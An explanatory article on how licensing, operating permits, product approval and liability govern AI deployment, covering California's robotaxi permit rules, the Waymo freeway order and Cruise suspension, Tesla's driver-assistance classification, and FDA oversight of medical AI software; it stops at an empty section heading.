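# Legal permission to deploy AI: how licensing, certification and liability govern the use of capable systems

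## Capability, legal permission and actual use

Legal permission to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) depends on rules about who may use a system, for what purpose and where. Governments have long used such rules to control medicines, aircraft and the practice of law, and many of the same rules now apply to software that drives a car, reads a scan or gives legal advice. They matter for AI governance because a system can often do a job before anyone may lawfully use it for that job. In the interval, an authority can demand evidence, set conditions or refuse permission, and people who want the system may look for another way to get it.

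### Three thresholds

Capability arrival is the point at which a system can do a task to a stated standard, whether or not anyone may lawfully use it. Legal permission means that the law allows a given party to use a given system for a given purpose in a given setting. Actual use is what people do with the system, lawfully or not.

Capability, legal permission and actual use can each come first. Imagine software that uses sound recordings of a passenger lift to detect worn cables. In one country the software matches the best human inspectors, but the law requires an inspector's signature, so building owners still pay for the visit. A neighbouring country legalises automated inspection to attract the industry, although no program can yet tell a worn cable from a noisy motor. In a third, building managers upload recordings to a general chatbot and cancel the inspector's visit, even though the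 chatbot is bad at the task and the law forbids the practice. The third case is informal use, which means use for a regulated purpose outside the permitted channel.

When a system counts as capable depends on the standard it has to meet. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an example standard for self-driving cars that would require, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. He based these figures on the risk of American driving in 2012. Under a stricter standard, the same car would count as capable at a later date.

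### Permission before, liability after

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids a use until a public authority, or a body it recognises, has allowed it. Gates differ in what officials examine. An operating permit lets a company run a system in stated places and conditions. Product approval allows the sale of a product for a stated purpose, after a review of evidence about it. A professional licence lets a person perform acts, such as prescribing, that the law reserves for licence holders. For the lift software, an operating permit would depend on how the operator runs its service, product approval on the program's error rate, and a professional licence on the training of whoever signs the report.

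Authorities often require more than one approval for the same technology. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. Builders of nuclear reactors likewise need a construction permit and then a licence to operate.

Certification, a formal finding that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, is a condition of deployment only where the law makes it one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that most current AI governance does not settle whether a system may be deployed. A hospital can follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework in full and still not know whether it may use a system. Auditors' reports are not licences either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already supervises AI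 sold as a medical device, so the paper overstates its case when it says that no formal mechanism exists for deciding whether a particular AI system may operate in a particular context.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under liability alone, nobody needs permission to start, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful. Tutt doubted that this would work for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data. Courts have no workable idea of a negligent algorithm as they do of a negligent person, and a self-driving car may cause one collision to avoid a worse one. Fault is also hard to trace. A trading program may lose money through bad luck even if its analysis of the market was correct, or it may lose money because it learned from noise. Several parties may also share the blame, because one firm can write the code, another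 sell the training data and a third have an employee confirm each trade.

Tutt conceded that there are also arguments against requiring approval in advance. Judges adapted accident law to the motor car without a central agency to approve each model first. Regulators can also pursue a narrow mission regardless of side effects, or focus on a hazard in the news while neglecting a larger one. Still, when a single failure could be grave and its cause hard to identify, compensation afterwards is a weak substitute for a check beforehand.

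### Which way the default runs

When no authority has ruled on a use, a legal default determines whether it is permitted. Under "allowed unless forbidden", the use is legal unless the authority finds a reason to intervene, whereas under "forbidden unless allowed", the applicant must first produce evidence to get permission. The default therefore also determines who is worse off when evidence is lacking.

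American drug law moved from allowing sales by default to requiring review first. As Tutt recounts, the Food and Drug Act of 1906 set minimum rules on purity and labelling, but anyone could sell any non-narcotic drug to anyone. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting antifreeze, to make it palatable to children, and did not test the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that gave the FDA new powers, including the power to review drugs before sale.

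Legal defaults can also move from restriction to permission. The US government once controlled the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

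### Permission attaches to a use

Authorities usually permit a use within limits, here called the permitted scope, rather than permitting or forbidding a capability as such. Vehicle regulators call these limits the operational design domain, medical device regulators call them the intended use, and professional boards call them the scope of practice. In Tutt's example, an agency approves a cruise-control algorithm for highways only. A driver who engages it on a city street is using it "off-label", and the agency could penalize that use, even though the car's ability to follow a lane is the same on both roads.

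Saparning puts the idea in formal terms. What an authority should judge is a deployment, made up of the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human supervision around it, the means of shutting it down and the intended use, always relative to one jurisdiction. The scheme scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how far the system's behaviour conforms to human goals and professional norms), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. It then approves the deployment only if

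min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where the letters stand for the five scores in that order and τ is the threshold for that jurisdiction and use. Taking the minimum means that excellent accuracy cannot make up for a missing off-switch. The formula has a flaw as written, though. Saparning defines the risk score by the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless someone inverts the scale, and externality has the same problem. The sounder part of the proposal is the list of what a permission has to specify. Change the supervision or the country, and the same model needs a fresh decision.

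The same model can be used lawfully for one task and unlawfully for another. A building manager may ask a chatbot how lift cables wear out, but it would be unlawful to substitute its answer for the statutory inspection.

### What a deployment gate is not

Other things keep capable systems out of use, and it is easy to credit a gate with their effects.

Limits on training or computing power apply when a model is being made, before anyone uses it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Lawfare noted no developer had passed at the time. The order did not require developers to get approval. Proposals to license advanced models go further, and some, such as the scheme that Mark and Scher analyse, would require approval for training as well as for release.

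A company may also choose to hold a model back. From outside, this can look the same as a legal restriction, but the company can reverse its decision at any time without breaking the law. Both kinds of restraint occurred in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and Waymo then chose to pause freeway rides in the rest of the country.

Slow organisational change is the hardest cause of delay to distinguish from a legal gate. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses the standard example of electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they had redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired and trained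 workers. No regulator was holding them up. Quicker approval would immediately help a hospital that is ready to use a tool and waiting for a permit, but not one that leaves an approved tool unused because nobody has reorganised the ward around it.

### From an "FDA for algorithms" to "normal technology"

The proposal to require approval for algorithms before they reach the market is about a decade old. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had argued in 2014 for a federal robotics commission. Tutt (2016), in a short first version of *An FDA for Algorithms*, suggested an agency that could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. The full article of 2017 rests on an analogy with drugs. Doctors can prescribe many medicines that nobody fully understands because their effects have been tested. Tutt expected the most important algorithms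 to be opaque in the same way. He proposed a scale running from fully predictable "white box" programs to systems able to improve themselves, under which most algorithms would face no scrutiny.

Tutt wanted one central agency because separate regulators might treat the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone. If permission is granted for a particular use, some of that difference is deliberate, because a drone failure and a car failure pose different hazards. When the phrase "FDA for AI" later became popular, the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA?* raised a separate worry that such an agency might issue certificates for completing checklists, distract from existing enforcement powers, and be influenced by the firms it regulates.

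Unlike Tutt, who asked what the law should do, Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025 how AI comes into use. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use through society). Each stage has its own limits on speed, so effects can lag behind gains in capability. For example, GPT-4's reported score in the top tenth of bar-exam candidates is little evidence of whether it can practise law, because the exam tests recall more than the skills lawyers use with clients.

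Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow in safety-critical work. Their main evidence is a list of about fifty applications in which institutions base decisions on predictions about individuals, such as criminal risk scoring and child-protection screening. Most still use decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to the difficulty of testing complex models. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool, sold by the health-records company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help to doctors in practice. They say regulation often enforces these limits, and give the FDA and the European Union's AI Act as examples.

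A list of old methods still in service is better evidence of slow diffusion than of any claim about legal gates, because it does not separate the effect of law from caution, cost or habit. The two authors call for more research into the causes. They come closer to isolating a legal effect with Cruise, a driverless-car company that they think fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, but their comparison covers only four companies.

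### The challenge from informal use

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital spends months in meetings before it buys a sepsis predictor, while its doctors open a chatbot on their own, type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed. The group cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. General-purpose systems need no installation or committee approval, so people can start using them before their institution adopts them or the rules that govern it cover them.

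Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argued that deployment is different from diffusion, and that what counts is how much people use a system and for what. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that majority included those who only had it transcribe dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor added that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation keep most doctors from handing over decisions to AI.

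The 76% and 12% figures measure different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. Both are also old by the standards of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but this figure also counts users without measuring how much they use it. The two sides disagree less about the law than they seem to. A doctor faces no legal check at the moment of consulting a general chatbot. The doctor is restrained by the risk that a board could withdraw their licence or a patient could sue, and both risks apply to the doctor rather than the software.

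In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their argument in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. They said that slow diffusion had only ever been a claim about economic effects. Misuse is different, because an attacker does not have to redesign a workplace or get approval from a compliance department. Against misuse, they favour stronger defences across society over restrictions on what developers may release. They regard such restrictions as precautionary and as a burden on firms that did not themselves cause the harm. Approval requirements for medical devices are also precautionary, but they fall on the party that wants to sell the device for medical use.

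None of this evidence bears on whether slow adoption would still matter if AI systems began improving their successors. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. A laboratory that uses its own model to speed up its research does not need the legal permissions required to treat patients or carry passengers. If such research set off a loop in which AI systems improved their successors, the group argues, slow adoption elsewhere would matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to deploying powerful systems. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture published in July 2026, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as this kind of self-improvement.

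## Operating permits: driverless vehicles

A company that runs driverless taxis needs an operating permit. American states have regulated the technology differently, so comparing them gives some idea of what such permits do. California grants permission in stages and can revoke part of it. Texas and Arizona allowed driverless trucks on their roads years before California did, and New York has required a person in the driver's seat.

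### California's permit sequence

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) forbids anyone to run a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road without its permission. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an autonomous vehicle using a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself within limits, and a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car can drive within its limits without a person, and a Level 5 car can do so under any conditions. California's permits cover Levels 3 to 5.

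A company with a new robotaxi first applies for a permit to test it with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take control at any moment. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not earn anything from the trip. After 50,000 test miles, it can apply for a driverless testing permit, which lets it leave the driver's seat empty but not charge fares. After another 50,000 miles, it can apply for a deployment permit, which covers commercial use.

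To carry paying passengers, a company with a deployment permit also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired passenger transport. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements. The DMV assesses whether the vehicle drives safely, while the commission reviews the service, including how the company protects passengers who ride without a driver. In August 2023 the commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, which already held DMV permits, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

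Each permit limits where and under what conditions a vehicle may drive itself. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant must state the roads and conditions for which it designed the vehicle, and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside them. It must also notify local authorities, but does not need their consent. A deployment permit has no expiry date, but a company must apply again, with an updated safety case and usually 25,000 more test miles, before it adds a type of road, enters a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or changes its operating hours. A company with permission to run robotaxis on city streets must therefore apply again before running them on freeways, even if the software can already drive there.

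### The rules of April 2026

California's DMV adopted the current version of these rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes, which include test distances of 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. An American motorist drives about 50,000 miles in four years, which is far too little to measure how often a vehicle causes serious injury. The rules therefore rely heavily on a second requirement, the safety case.

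A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By Covington's count, the applicant has to cover 14 areas, including the vehicle's hardware and software, its cybersecurity, its remote staff and its procedures after an incident. Covington contrasts these requirements with the safety reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, has invited for almost a decade. Those reports are voluntary, most are general descriptions, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them. California's officials will assess each safety case and may bring in outside experts.

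The legal test for approval changed as well. Previously the DMV had to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". It must now find that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define this phrase. The new wording is more realistic, since no car is free of risk, but it leaves officials to decide how much risk is reasonable and gives applicants no numerical target.

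Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV describes this as citing companies for moving violations, but its deployment rules set no fine. In practice, the notice is a report to the DMV, which controls the company's permit. The company must forward it within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official request, direct their fleets out of an emergency zone.

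The DMV can respond to a problem without suspending the whole permit. It may reduce the fleet, shrink the service area, bar driving on certain types of road or in bad weather, shorten operating hours or require a person in the vehicle. A suspension normally requires 30 days' notice, but a restriction can take effect at once if officials find an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force while the company waits. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has corrected the fault.

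Some of these rules may not survive legal challenges. Covington suggests that requiring a voice link and a light showing that the driving system is on may amount to regulating vehicle design, which federal law largely reserves to NHTSA. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to sue.

### Where the trucks went

Until April 2026, California's DMV barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which ruled out most freight trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the roads (Mishra, 2026), but the DMV's ban remained in force until the department adopted new rules.

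Carrier Atlas, a trucking information service, reports that many companies based in California tested their largest trucks in places such as Texas because they had no clear legal way to do so at home. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* concludes that the state lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, although several developers have their offices in California.

Commercial operation without a driver also began in Texas. Around the start of 2025, Kodiak Robotics, a Californian company, delivered its first driverless trucks to a customer that hauls sand for oil wells in the Permian Basin, largely on private roads. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, began driverless freight runs on public highways between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with very few trucks. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the observer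 did not drive. By October its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a driver, roughly what one ordinary long-haul truck covers in a year.

Kodiak is better evidence than Aurora that California's ban redirected activity, because Kodiak already had its engineers in the state. Aurora might have chosen Texas anyway for its long interstate routes, heavy freight traffic and mild winters. The ban clearly kept the first driverless trucks out of California. It is much less clear that it delayed the technology, because developers could build and sell their systems in other states, and even there they began on a small scale.

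The new California rules let truck companies count some of that earlier testing. A company needs a million test miles before deployment, half with a safety driver and half without, and some may be driven in other states. CCJ puts the limit on those miles at 400,000 in total, while Covington's reading would allow 800,000, with only 200,000 required in California. The regulation allows up to 400,000 miles outside California "on either" testing permit and requires at least 100,000 in the state. Covington applies both figures to each phase, which seems the better reading.

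A company can count miles driven outside California only if it files the same reports that California would have required for them. California can therefore judge a truck partly by its record on Texan roads, after Texans have borne the risk of the early trials. Trucks must keep to specified routes, and may use roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a Kodiak executive welcomed the rules for allowing innovation under strong state oversight.

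### New York, and cars without a steering wheel

New York has no comparable sequence of steps. Its law has allowed autonomous vehicles on public roads only for tests with a licensed person in the driver's seat. In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo permission to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn on those terms. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited robotaxi services outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

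A company refused a permit in California can drive more miles or repair its safety case. In New York, more evidence would not help, because the company has to persuade legislators to change the law. New York's prohibition is also easy to enforce, since the police would notice a fleet of sensor-covered cars in Manhattan, whereas anyone can ask a general chatbot for a diagnosis in private. Firms that New York turns away take their cars to another state, and New Yorkers continue to ride with human drivers.

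State permission is not always enough, because the federal government sets the standards for how manufacturers build vehicles. Several of these standards assume a human driver and refer to equipment such as a brake pedal or mirrors. Waymo has largely avoided the problem by fitting its system to ordinary cars that keep their steering wheels. A company that wants to leave out the manual controls must either design a vehicle that still meets every standard or ask NHTSA for an exemption. California accepts such a vehicle only with proof that it meets the standards or has an exemption.

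Manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale, so the exemption adds an approval step that most cars do not go through. The applicant identifies the standards the vehicle cannot meet and presents evidence, for instance that it would be at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA invites public comment, decides whether an exemption serves the public interest and may attach conditions. As the law stood in early 2026, an exemption on safety grounds lasted up to two years, was renewable, and covered no more than 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months. That cap allows a trial in a few cities but is too low for mass production.

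The process has been slow. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro became the first to get such an exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small low-speed van with no room for people. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that it planned for its subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA had still not decided when GM gave up the project in 2024. In June 2025 the agency promised to decide applications within months rather than years. That August it granted Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, a separate exemption for research and demonstrations, and Zoox began giving free rides in Las Vegas the following month. NHTSA also plans to revise the standards themselves, after which many designs would no longer need an exemption.

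### The freeway order against Waymo

Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. The following spring, several of its cars drove into closed construction zones. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA cited 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone. In May the company halted freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and in June it recalled thousands of vehicles for a software update. Freeway service returned at the end of July. By then, Waymo had updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

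The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

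The DMV acted on 11 November. A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones with construction crews and equipment present. They added that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, introduced after similar events on 18 May. That history makes the decision easier to defend, because one attempted fix had already failed and a promise of another was little reassurance.

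MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order amended Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits only as they apply to freeways. Waymo may still carry passengers on other California streets. The order did not affect its permission to test with a safety driver, and Potter reports that the company has continued freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. In effect, the DMV sent Waymo's freeway driving back to the first stage of the permit sequence, where the company can use tests with a safety driver to gather evidence for a return to driverless operation.

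Waymo then went further than the law required by suspending freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but a software fault revealed near Burlingame may well exist in Phoenix too. Once a regulator had found an imminent hazard, Waymo would also have struggled to justify a work-zone injury anywhere else.

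To regain freeway access, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their permitted scope. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The DMV had not said when it would decide on freeway access.

### How a safer car can still be a hazard

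Waymo's published safety record looks hard to reconcile with the order. According to Potter, the company claims that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human-driven vehicles, and 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its cars passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, so a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The crash figure and the DMV's finding can both be sound, because Waymo's figure is an average over all its driving and counts only crashes. Freeway service had been open to passengers in Los Angeles for only about six months when the company paused it in May, so the average reflects city streets far more than freeways. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the California incidents, so they would not add to an injury total, however close a car came to a road worker.

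The DMV was applying a test about what could happen next. California DMV defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless officials restrict operations before they can finish investigating. A good average can conceal such a condition. Let the injury-crash rate of human drivers be 1, and imagine that robotaxis spend one mile in a thousand near closed work zones, where their rate is 20. On all other roads their rate is 0.16. The overall rate is then

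0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 0.16 ≈ 0.18,

or 82% below the human rate, although in this invented case the cars are twenty times as dangerous as an average human driver near a work crew.

Robotaxis with the same software may also all make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a line of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but a whole fleet may misread it, as the three cars near Burlingame suggest. This is a reason to act on a small number of incidents, since each is evidence of how thousands of vehicles might behave.

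The DMV published no evidence with the order that Waymo's cars enter work zones more often than human drivers do. Its stated grounds include no rate per freeway mile, and human drivers also kill road workers. The restriction may also do harm, because some passengers will take longer routes on surface streets and others will switch to human-driven cars, which by Waymo's own figures injure more people. The DMV had good reason to think a particular hazard was real and uncorrected, but it did not show that closing every freeway to Waymo would reduce injuries overall.

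### Cruise, 2023

California's earlier action against Cruise was far broader. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing statewide. Cruise could still test vehicles with a safety driver.

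The DMV gave two main reasons. It considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by at first showing officials only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody from Cruise had told the officials about the dragging.

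That second accusation sets the case apart from Waymo's. Restricting a service road by road works only if officials can trust the company's account of what its vehicles do on each road. Without that trust, they have little basis for deciding which part of the service is safe to continue. Under current rules, misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension.

The DMV's powers have also changed since then. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Today it could order the reduction under an explicit list of graded restrictions. Being able to bar a company's vehicles from freeways but leave them on city streets may lead officials to act earlier than they would if their main formal option were to shut the business down.

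Within days Cruise stopped all its driverless service nationwide, whereas Waymo in 2026 paused only freeway rides. Cruise never recovered its position, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension contributed to that decision, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money that expansion would have taken. The case therefore does not show that losing a permit is enough to destroy a company.

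### Driver assistance and the Level 2 exception

A manufacturer can put much of the same technology on the road without any of these permits if a person remains responsible for driving. California's permit rules start at Level 3. A Level 2 system may steer, change lanes and stop at traffic lights, but it still counts as driver assistance if the human driver has to supervise it continuously. That person is legally the driver and must obey the traffic laws, though a court may still hold the manufacturer partly liable for a crash.

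Tesla has built its consumer business on this classification. It sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can handle most of a journey but requires the owner to pay attention and be ready to take over. Owners in California can use it on freeways and city streets, and no safety case or minimum number of test miles is required. A company that removes the driver needs permission for each type of road. The rule makes sense if a watchful human catches the software's mistakes, but less so as the software improves, because people struggle to stay alert when they rarely have anything to do.

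California has tried to keep a vehicle's label from deciding whether the permit rules apply. The California DMV's rules cover any vehicle that is capable of Level 3 driving or that its maker designed to be. To determine a vehicle's level, officials may use demonstrations, reports from other agencies and news coverage. Another provision restricts advertising by treating a company's terms as a claim that a car is autonomous if they would lead a reasonably prudent person to think it is.

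The DMV used its powers over advertising against Tesla. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had changed its marketing and would not be suspended. The case changed what Tesla could call the product but did not affect owners' use of it.

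The same classification limits Tesla's taxi business in California. As of early 2026, the company held a DMV permit for testing with a safety driver, but none for driverless testing or deployment. Its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers with the assistance system switched on, under an ordinary charter permit from the Public Utilities Commission. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with the system, and they needed no testing permit because it is classed as driver assistance. Those miles do not count towards deployment, because the California DMV counts only autonomous miles driven under a testing permit.

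Tesla could move faster in Texas because a 2017 state law let companies run driverless vehicles without a special permit if the vehicles met basic requirements, such as being insured and able to obey traffic laws. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 began offering some rides with no employee on board. The legislature had meanwhile passed a law requiring commercial driverless operators to obtain state authorisation, which took practical effect in May 2026. Applicants mostly certify their own compliance and supply a plan for emergency services. There is no minimum test mileage, but the state can suspend or revoke the authorisation if their vehicles prove dangerous. A Tesla owner in Austin who uses the supervised system on the way to work does not need authorisation and remains the driver.

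## Product approval: medical AI as a regulated device

Medical software in the United States has a dividing line much like the one between driver assistance and driverless cars. Which side a product falls on depends largely on what its developer says it is for. If the stated purpose is medical, the company usually needs the FDA to review its evidence before selling the product. A single FDA decision then covers every hospital that buys it.

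### How intended use makes software a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from labels, advertising and other evidence. Suppose two companies sell phone apps that use the same code to count a sleeper's breaths, one as a relaxation aid and the other as a test for pneumonia. Only the pneumonia test is a device. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose also stays outside FDA review, even though patients ask it for diagnoses.

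A company's wording can affect whether the FDA treats its product as a medical device. In July 2025 the FDA sent the fitness company WHOOP a warning letter about a wristband feature that estimated blood pressure. The National Law Review reports that the agency cited the company's references to daily estimates and "medical grade" insights. At the time, the FDA regarded any blood pressure measurement as medical because doctors use it to diagnose hypertension. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the agency reversed this position in January 2026. A non-invasive wearable that reports blood pressure can now count as a "general wellness" product if it is intended strictly for wellness and meets other conditions. For these low-risk products, the FDA uses what it calls enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce rules that may still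 legally apply.

The FDA closed the WHOOP letter in June 2026, after the company changed the product and its labelling. Budhraja (2026), writing for the health-data firm Sahha, points out that the sensor had not changed. A wearer with dangerously high blood pressure still sees a number, but the company's legal position depends on whether it tells the wearer that the number may indicate disease. The company therefore has a reason to say less about what its product can detect.

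Product approval restrains sellers much more than doctors. Federal law does not let the FDA regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor may generally use an authorised device for a purpose its label does not mention, but the manufacturer may not promote it for that purpose.

### Decision support outside FDA review

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), these include programs for hospital administration, electronic patient records and healthy living unrelated to disease. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do.

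Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out four conditions for that exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. A program that reads chest X-rays therefore needs authorisation however clearly it shows the basis for its findings, while one that compares a patient's notes with treatment guidelines may not.

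The FDA began interpreting these conditions less strictly in January 2026. It had previously required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. According to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, many developers had therefore designed their programs to show several options even when only one made clinical sense. The new guidance accepts a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It also accepts some risk scores, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke calculated from test results and lifestyle.

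Cooley says single-recommendation software can fall outside the device definition. FDA training slides instead place it under enforcement discretion, which would make it a device for which the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements. The difference matters to a company planning a product for several years, because later FDA leadership could withdraw the policy without a new law. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA revised it without first seeking public comment, according to another article in the National Law Review.

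Software remains a device if clinicians must act on its advice at once. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) provides better evidence. In the study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The readers could see the images themselves, which suggests that being able to check a recommendation is weak protection.

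This boundary influences what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most medical tools using generative AI, which produces new text or images, were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies have concentrated on administrative tools and on software that follows established guidelines, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Some of these products would exist under any rules, since hospitals have plenty of paperwork to automate. But a company that could build either a note-taking tool or a diagnostic one can start selling the note-taking tool much sooner.

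### Three routes through the FDA

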